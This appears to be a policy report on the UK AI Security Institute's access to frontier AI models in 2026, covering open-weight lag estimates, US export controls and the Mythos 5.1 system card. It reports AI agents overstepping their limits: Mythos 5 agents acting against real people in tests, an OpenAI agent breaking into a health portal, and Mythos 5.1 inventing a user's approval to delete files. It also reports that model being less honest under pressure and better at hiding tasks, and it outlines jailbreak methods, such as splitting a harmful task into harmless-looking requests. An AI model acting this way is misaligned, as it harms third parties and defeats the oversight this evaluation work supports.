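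Narayan did not explain these sensitivities, but there is a reasonable case for keeping quiet. If AISI confirmed that it had an unreleased model, competitors would learn that a launch was close. Companies hand over their models voluntarily and may stop if this brings them unwelcome publicity. Publishing a full list of tested models could also harm security by revealing which ones AISI had not tested. The previous, Conservative government took a similar position in May 2024, when Viscount Camrose said the institute would publish findings where appropriate, given proprietary, sensitive or national security information (Parallel Parliament).

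The commercial argument is weaker once a model is on sale, and the MP had asked about models that were already public. AISI can also publish quickly when the developer agrees, as it did with Mythos Preview. The government could confirm after each release whether AISI had received early access, without giving details of the tests.

Without such confirmation, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are keeping their promises. If AISI publishes no result for a model, it may have had no access, or it may have tested the model and kept the findings secret. Narayan said in October 2025 that AISI tests models both before and after deployment (Parallel Parliament), so the total number of models tested does not help much either.

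In the Commons on 20 May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's pre-release analysis of AI models had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Westminster Brief). The minister replied that many of those images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. MPs did not know whether AISI had seen the relevant version of Grok before release, which hampered their scrutiny. If AISI had seen it, the weakness might have been in the tests or in xAI's response to them; otherwise, the problem might have been access.

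Narayan was more open at the July 2026 hearing. eWeek reported that he named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies giving early access to their recent core models, which answered the January question for two of the four companies. He did not name xAI or Meta, but this does not prove that either had refused.

### DeepSeek R1 and the UK response

DeepSeek R1 was an open-weight model. Its developer had published its weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training, so anyone could download, run and alter it. Commentators compared it with OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of the time, and DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download chart.

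Within days, journalists were asking Peter Kyle, then science secretary, whether people should use DeepSeek. He told Walters, Maitlis and Goodall, in *DeepSeek*, that people should decide for themselves for the time being, because the government had not yet "had time to fully understand it". He called this a good reason to warn against the app, which he said he had no plans to download himself. He would not say whether the UK was investigating DeepSeek specifically, but described looking into such advances as "routine".

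Feryal Clark, a minister in Technology Secretary Peter Kyle's department, warned about the risks to users' data but did not announce a ban. She said the UK would monitor developments around DeepSeek's model, Claims Journal (2025) reported on 3 February. Later that month, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that DeepSeek had shown how sudden and unpredictable innovation could be (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

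A peer asked the government what assessment it had made of the risk DeepSeek posed to national security. On 26 February Lord Vallance, a science minister, answered that AISI tests advanced systems "wherever they come from, and whether open or closed" (Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2025)). He did not say whether AISI had tested R1 or what it had found.

DeepSeek raised two separate risks. Using the app sends data to a Chinese company, and a minister can warn people about that without testing the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, without sending data to DeepSeek, but can also remove its safeguards. Officials needed to test what the model could do to judge how much this would help an attacker. Kyle's admission that the government did not yet understand R1 was therefore accurate.

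### What testing after release can and cannot repair

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, AISI can test the model as often as it likes, without the company's permission or a release deadline. Its staff can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception and train the model further to remove refusals. With a closed model, they can do this only if the developer gives them deep access.

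The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned that a company might give testers one version of a model and then sell another with different safety features. Testing published weights avoids this problem, because AISI can test the same file that an attacker would download. But the weights do not reveal what data the developer used in training, and the Ada Lovelace Institute says that not knowing this makes unexpected abilities harder to spot.

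The government counts reducing risk "from day one" as a benefit of AISI's early tests (Parallel Parliament), and testing after release comes too late to do that. If AISI first sees an open-weight model after release, it has no chance to persuade the developer to fix a fault before launch or to delay the launch. The developer can publish an improved version later but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

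A delay in testing does less lasting damage when a model is closed than when its weights are open. When Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI after release, it still controlled access to the model and could have added filters, blocked users or withdrawn it. But the public had been able to use the model before AISI examined it. A late test of an open-weight model is mainly useful for telling defenders what attackers now have and helping officials estimate what will come next.

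### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

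To measure the lag, AISI finds an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counts the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific cyber skill, and gave every model five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens. It also ran the models ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

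| Open-weight model | Test | Closest earlier closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. When a model got stuck, AISI also could not tell whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. The short tasks are limited too, since only 8 of the 70 are at expert level.

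Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI's staff got round this by retrying a few times. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

AISI says its setup probably underestimates the open models slightly, because staff did not tune the tools and instructions for them. It also warns that the results cover only cyber skills and do not support conclusions about other abilities.

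Wider tests give somewhat longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind across several fields, according to Signal and Syntax. By contrast, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models on some cyber benchmarks. The lag depends heavily on the tasks tested, so officials need an estimate based on tasks that match the threat they are considering.

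### Using the lag as a forecast

If AISI has tested a closed model, officials can add the usual lag between closed and open models to its release date to estimate when an open model will offer similar abilities without enforceable safeguards. AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An official using the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months would have expected an open model to match it between August and December. GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks in June, two months before the earliest forecast date. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then made no further progress, so the forecast could still hold for complete attacks. But a defender who had planned for August would have prepared too late for attacks that needed only the skills tested by the short tasks.

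The forecast was too late because the lag had shrunk, and the lag could grow or shrink again. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a method called distillation. They did not prove this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If distillation helps open models catch up, restricting access to a closed model might lengthen the lag, since fewer people could collect its outputs.

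Officials would most like to forecast when open models will match Mythos Preview. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported that AISI said open models could soon gain similar cyber capabilities. But AISI cautions that the lag it measured between open and frontier models does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from before those jumps. Officials can reasonably plan for a lag of 4 months, but should not assume that open models will take at least that long.

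The method also requires testing the closed model. If AISI has not tested it, officials can still estimate when an open equivalent might appear, but they will not know which abilities to prepare for.

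## US government limits on foreign access, June to October 2026

Before June 2026, AISI could test a closed American model if the developer agreed. That month the US government began to control which foreigners could use the newest models, and the developer's agreement was no longer always enough.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21pm that Friday (10:21pm in London), it received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

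The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep weapons and sensitive technology from leaving a country. Under US rules, giving a foreigner access to such technology inside the United States can also count as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

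Anthropic said the order took effect immediately, while a peer later told the House of Lords that the company had "less than 90 minutes" to comply. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, did not explain the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the US Treasury Secretary about it. Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information that could help in a cyberattack. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and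 that Amodei had declined.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

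The US government still had grounds for caution. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using a model that Anthropic itself ranks above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. On 12 June nobody could rule out that a small bypass would lead to a larger one. This is a good argument for suspending the model altogether, but a weaker one for an order that applied only to foreigners, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

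On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic and US officials were still discussing when other Mythos partners, including foreign ones, could regain access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said it undercut global safety and governance.

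The UK received no special treatment, though British newspapers reported that Downing Street had asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and that US officials indicated they were more likely to lift the controls for every country at once. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, denied to Politico that the government had made such a request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, a Russian summary of the coverage.

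### Having tested a model once

The House of Lords discussed the suspension on 16 June, while Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were still switched off. A minister told peers that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release, and had used it to identify risks in advance. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, she also said that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators, and that many basic precautions would make the new capabilities less effective.

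One peer asked whether the US government would lift the controls if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The minister said the UK was in touch with US officials, but that it was not for her to discuss American export decisions.

Her statement about testing was reassuring about the past. AISI had examined the models, so officials already had their own evidence of what the models could do and did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic or the US government. If the order had been issued a few weeks earlier, it could have prevented AISI from examining them. AISI's San Francisco office would not have helped, because the order applied by nationality, not location.

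But a single test goes out of date. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards during the suspension, so AISI's pre-launch results applied to safeguards that customers no longer had. Anthropic says CAISI, the US testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards, but does not mention AISI in that passage. A British official in early July would have needed a new test to know whether AISI's earlier methods still worked.

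The first test had also been short. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (staff who try to defeat a model's safeguards), wrote that his colleagues had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5. According to The Stack, he described a few hours of initial work and two more days of testing. Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak is consistent with this, but AISI would have needed more time with the model to find out how close it had come.

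Some faults appear only when testers test a model again. In AISI's cyber tests in July, after the US government had lifted the controls, Mythos 5 agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If the order had stayed in force, British officials would still have had their pre-launch results but might never have seen this behaviour themselves. The minister did not tell peers whether AISI could use either model during the suspension.

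### From an emergency order to regular review

The US government began building its own review system before it sent the June order. In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two older agreements had been open to renegotiation and now had updated terms.

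On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. They would also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. Developers could offer these models to the US government for voluntary review, with a 30-day window, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

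*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that under the order US officials would see a model before allies or any other "trusted partner". RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission's AI Office published legal powers to require access to general-purpose models. The US threshold, unlike the EU's rules, is not public.

The American system remained formally voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order disclaimed any power to make developers obtain a licence or clearance before releasing a model. But officials soon asked for more than a review. In late June two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the science office, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved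 partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

Two people told CNBC that by July the government was also approving the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak (Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official disagreed, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz (2026)).

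The companies may have been legally free to refuse these requests, but after 12 June they knew that the Commerce Department could cut off a model's foreign customers in one evening. RUSI likewise notes that the government can command what companies now offer voluntarily. A request from the White House therefore carries more weight than one from AISI, which has no such power behind it.

In early August the administration met technology companies to finalise a pre-release security review for closed models. The review did not cover open-weight models. It was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

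The Financial Times reported that the UK Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian summary on the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika. The order came before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI at the start of September.

### The request to keep models from British testers

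On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

The senior official defended the policy to Politico, saying that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American companies shared the models with partners.

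There is a strong case for limiting foreign access. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws will probably find some in systems that American hospitals, banks and government departments use. Until those flaws are fixed, each additional organisation that has the model adds to the risk that the model or its findings will leak. A government also has a particular duty to its own citizens, and no ally has a right to see an American company's unreleased product first.

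Recent incidents strengthened the case for a US review before foreign testing. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. American officials could also cite AISI's own July tests. A review would give officials a chance to discover such behaviour and agree precautions.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, UK government officials had already told the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, ITPro reports. On this reading, American organisations were benefiting first from the best models, and security was at most part of the reason. The June order gives this some support, since it restricted access by nationality rather than by how people used the models.

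Other evidence fits the protectionist reading less well. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. That is compatible with the US official's account if American reviewers had finished with Astra before AISI began, but the order of testing is not public. The evidence does not show whether security, commercial advantage or both influenced the policy.

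The length of the review matters more to AISI than the motive. If the US government finished its review well before a launch, AISI could still test the model and ask the developer to fix faults. If the developer released the model as soon as the American review ended, AISI would receive it at the same time as customers, or later. The 30-day window in the June order gives a rough idea of the possible delay, but no official has said publicly that the September request had the same limit.

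A British official told Bloomberg that Politico's report was correct, according to Business Standard. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The UK government's statement said only that AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and the companies. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model beyond Mythos 5.1.

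It is therefore uncertain whether the loss of access, which lasted only a few weeks, affected Mythos 5.1 alone or other models too. ITPro linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had launched on 22 September, but neither company replied when ITPro asked for confirmation.

### Access restored in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The report, summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), attributed the change to lobbying by Narayan.

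Butcher describes the September intervention as an order that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico had described it as a request that Anthropic appeared to be following. In future cases, a developer might decline a request and give AISI a model anyway, but a legal order would leave it no choice. Anthropic has not publicly said that the White House asked it to exclude AISI from Mythos 5.1.

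Narayan confirmed part of the Telegraph's account the next day, when he announced that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon and other new models. The Indian Express reports that he did not name all of the models.

Argon is weak evidence that the September restriction had ended. Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google may have been free to share Argon throughout. A result for a new OpenAI or Anthropic model would be better evidence, if it included the date AISI received the model. So would confirmation that AISI had since examined Mythos 5.1.

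When reporters asked about access, Narayan said the UK had a long-standing relationship of trust with the United States. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, though he would not call the outcome permanent. The reports of the restoration mention no end date, guarantee or published terms, so officials have to plan for another interruption.

One response is to build more of the technology in the UK. Lord Tarassenko proposed in June that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, should lead work on a British model, which he said would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. The minister answered that the UK could gain more influence by supplying parts of the AI industry that other countries need, such as specialised chips. Neither plan would let AISI examine the next American model, though influence over chips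 might help the UK negotiate access. A British model would mainly reduce the harm to users when the US government cuts off an American one.

### Whether American results could replace British tests

British officials could still get evidence from a US review if the two governments shared their results. In April 2024 their AI safety institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange experts. They published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December, according to the AI Security Institute. Both developers had given the two governments early access.

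CAISI, which succeeded the American institute, can run useful tests. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers supply versions with reduced safeguards and that CAISI's new agreements allow testing in classified facilities. British officials would want these conditions for a cyber test.

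British officials would probably find CAISI's results about capability the easiest to use, because a model's ability to find software flaws does not depend on the tester's nationality. The two institutes also reached broadly similar estimates of how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails the frontier. But the estimates differed by up to three months, which is a large gap when models' cyber skills are improving so fast. Officials would need to know which tasks CAISI had used and how much computing power it had allowed.

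Findings about safeguards are harder to transfer. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". AISI's red team, testing the pre-launch version, had reported substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak after a few days. Both could be right, since safeguards can be stronger than any earlier ones and still fail against a skilled attacker. But an official who had only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view would have been much more reassured than one who had spoken to AISI.

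The reviewers may also be answering different questions. The White House said it wanted to secure US systems, so a test might concentrate on software that American agencies use and leave out systems that matter more in Britain. If British officials received only a short statement that a model had passed, they would not know whether the agents had behaved strangely during the test. To find out, they would need records of the individual runs, or the chance to ask CAISI to repeat them.

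The US process for measuring AI models' cyber skills is classified, but this obstacle may be manageable. The UK and US already exchange secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, so the US government could pass detailed results to AISI or GCHQ without publishing them.

Neither government's public statements about the September request show how much CAISI shares with AISI. British spokespeople said AISI worked closely with the US government on testing, and Narayan said in October that the two were working together to assess new models. Neither the spokespeople nor Narayan explained whether CAISI passes on full records or just conclusions, whether it does so before a model's release, or whether the 2024 agreement still governs the exchange. Cooperation may be much closer than the public statements show.

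Even with a full exchange of results, British officials would lose time if they had to wait for a 30-day American review to end before seeing any. Defenders have 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up, and the wait would take up between a seventh and a quarter of that. Sharing results during the review would avoid most of the loss.

Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The UK could ask for a guarantee that covers test results as well as models, with a deadline for sharing the results and a right to request further tests. The guarantee would still depend on the US government honouring it, but it would give British officials some evidence to use when they cannot have the model.

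## Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026: what could be known without testing it

The US government had lifted its June export controls by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic did not show AISI the new model, though no published order stopped it from doing so.

### The release and the government's reply

Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it limited access because the model can do sensitive cyber security and biology research that people could misuse. It said it was working to give more users access.

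This explains why the public could not have the model, but not why a government testing body could not. Ticong points out that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organisations, and AISI had still tested it. Anthropic has not publicly explained the change. One possible reason is the incident in July, when Mythos 5 agents acted against real people during AISI's tests. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. But according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that comparable US organisations did get access to Mythos 5.1, which a general pause would not explain.

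Without early access to Mythos 5.1, AISI lost a few days of testing and the chance to influence the model's safeguards before launch. In September 2025 Anthropic had said that it gave government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information and configurations it did not sell. The researchers' findings had led Anthropic to change its defences.

Sources told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside AISI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than its US counterpart, CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions, and thought a UK strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either. It began testing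 the older Mythos 5 that week, after months of talks.

Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and added that it could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was the best-funded body of its kind in the world, continued to work with Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before. Neither reply, as reported, included a judgement about Mythos 5.1.

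MPs were finding it hard to question AISI directly. In the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, committee chair Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting and had then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. He wanted an answer by 15 September. He was gathering evidence on AI and the workforce, and his letter did not mention Mythos 5.1.

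De Zoete said in a letter published that month that no organisation outside the US had the model. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as adding that AISI was in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic and had "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers".

### When one model can stand in for another

De Zoete and the Cabinet Office both responded to concern about one model by pointing to AISI's work on others. The argument behind this is that AISI does not need to test every release. If it tests the models that mark a jump in capability for the whole industry, it will know roughly what rival models can do.

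This is reasonable for broad planning. GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Mythos 5.1. If AISI found that Astra could carry out a certain kind of attack, defenders should prepare for that attack whichever company's model an attacker uses.

The argument is weaker when officials need to know about a particular skill, because two models can look alike on one test and differ on another. In June OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). These close scores were weak grounds for testing only one of the models, because CyberGym only measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview had already scored 83% in April, and Anthropic has since dropped the benchmark because top models score too close to the maximum.

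Models that find software flaws about equally often can differ widely in how well they exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model looks for flaws in open-source software and then tries to exploit them. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0%, and Opus 5, the model Anthropic had released just before, in 79.4%. Opus 5 would have been a good stand-in for Mythos 5.1 at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them. Mythos 5.1 achieved the highest grade of exploit, taking control of what the program does next, on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

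Each company builds its own safeguards, so officials can't learn anything about Anthropic's from a test of Astra's.

AISI would also have to decide, before testing them, which models mark a jump in capability. Anthropic has an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on it, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, which includes both other scores. By this measure the new model was a small step, and AISI could leave it untested without missing a jump.

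METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release and found that it did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a task about training a small language model quickly. METR thought this was consistent with an above-trend increase in some skills relevant to AI research, though it also thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. A model that improves by an ordinary amount on average can therefore improve much more in one skill, and that skill may be what matters for national security.

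### The system card

Anthropic published the system card on the day of release. It is more than 200 pages long and was the most detailed evidence British officials had. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, under conditions that outsiders could not reproduce without its help. It ran the cyber tests with safeguards off, and biology and chemistry specialists used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

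Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its strongest model yet for cyber tasks. In one test, it had to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla has since fixed. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98%), compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 52% for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's normal protections, so these rates do not measure success against real users. Anthropic put the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, meaning it still needs human input to complete large operations, but said it was getting closer to the upper tier.

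Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Two chemistry experts who tried the model rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. The median score from the biology experts was 2.

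An official could reasonably treat the successes as a minimum for what the model can do, with some caution about how Anthropic scored them. On one exploit benchmark, for example, Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 itself to check whether its exploits had used the intended flaw. Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate the model's cyber skill, because a reputation for it attracts some customers but also export controls.

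The scores do not show the most the model can do. On another benchmark, ExploitBench, Anthropic used the benchmark's standard software instead of a set-up designed for its own model. When that software prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep trying after it had stopped early, the model completed an average of 12.6 of the 16 stages, up from 11.8. On the Firefox test, its 98% success rate is close to the maximum, and it might do equally well on a much harder test.

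METR came closest to estimating the upper limit of the model's abilities, but only for AI research. It had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and a staff interview. It became more confident about the upper limit by using a source it could not disclose, so British officials who had only the published summary could not check that part of the reasoning. METR also did not cover cyber attacks or biological weapons, which AISI would have tested.

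All the outside tests of cyber safeguards in the system card were done on Fable 5.1, the public version. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on it and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, its testers produced a working exploit by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

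These results are encouraging, but AISI's staff had made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 within days. Officials could not tell whether Anthropic had improved its defences or AISI was better at breaking them. For Mythos 5.1, which has fewer blocks, much depends on how well Anthropic vets the users and what it notices them doing, and tests of Fable 5.1 do not measure either.

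The system card is least reliable as evidence about unprompted behaviour, though Anthropic is frank about the faults it found. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and rated Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 overall but better than Mythos 5. It found the model less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and, on some tests, better than earlier ones at carrying out a hidden task unnoticed. Anthropic's monitoring of real use inside the company caught rare cases of the model getting round restrictions. In one, the model invented a quotation from a user to approve a deletion.

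Officials had a recent example of how such an assessment can go wrong. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it rated the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to the older Opus 4.8's. The next month, Mythos 5 agents took unsanctioned action against real people in AISI's tests. In the new system card, Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught the recent incidents and its own evaluations did not. It also says its simulated sessions include few very long tasks or situations with several agents. It has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

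In another, smaller incident, an outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files it should not have had access to in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Partners had made two other observations, which Anthropic considered less concerning but could not describe without a third party's approval, so readers of the system card cannot check that judgement.

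### Fable 5.1 as a substitute

Fable 5.1 went on general sale on the same day, so officials could have tested it as ordinary customers. It has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5.1, so Mythos 5.1 can do any task that Fable 5.1 completes. If Fable 5.1 refuses a task, that does not show whether Mythos 5.1 could do it.

How much this helps depends on how often the safeguards step in. Suppose they block a share b of the attempts at a task, and the model succeeds in a share s of the remaining attempts. Leaving chance variation aside, the success rate m of an unblocked Mythos 5.1 under the same conditions must lie in this range:

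(1 − b) × s ≤ m ≤ (1 − b) × s + b

The left-hand side assumes that Mythos 5.1 would have failed every blocked attempt, and the right-hand side assumes that it would have succeeded in all of them. If the safeguards block 10 of 100 attempts and Fable 5.1 succeeds in 60 of the other 90, m is between 60% and 70%. If they block 95 and it succeeds in 4 of the other 5, m is between 4% and 99%. Better tools or a larger computing budget could raise the model's success rate above even the upper figure.

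Dangerous cyber tasks are much closer to the second example. Anthropic says its classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests it tried. On most interfaces, a blocked cyber request goes to the older Opus 4.8, which answers it instead. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. In one outside test of coding agents, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. An official who ran a cyber test on Fable 5.1 without checking which model had answered could have badly underestimated Mythos 5.1.

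Officials could have tested some relevant skills directly on Fable 5.1, which lets all customers search source code for flaws and will do long programming jobs with no obvious connection to hacking. But according to Anthropic's figures, Mythos 5.1's ability to find flaws had hardly changed. The improvement was in writing exploits, which Fable 5.1 is designed to block.

Officials could also observe Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product Anthropic runs on the model to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs. Anthropic says the product is available to all Claude Enterprise customers. If that included British customers, they could benefit from the model's work without having access to the model. Officials who tried the product would learn how useful Mythos 5.1 is to defenders, but little about how it would respond to an attacker.

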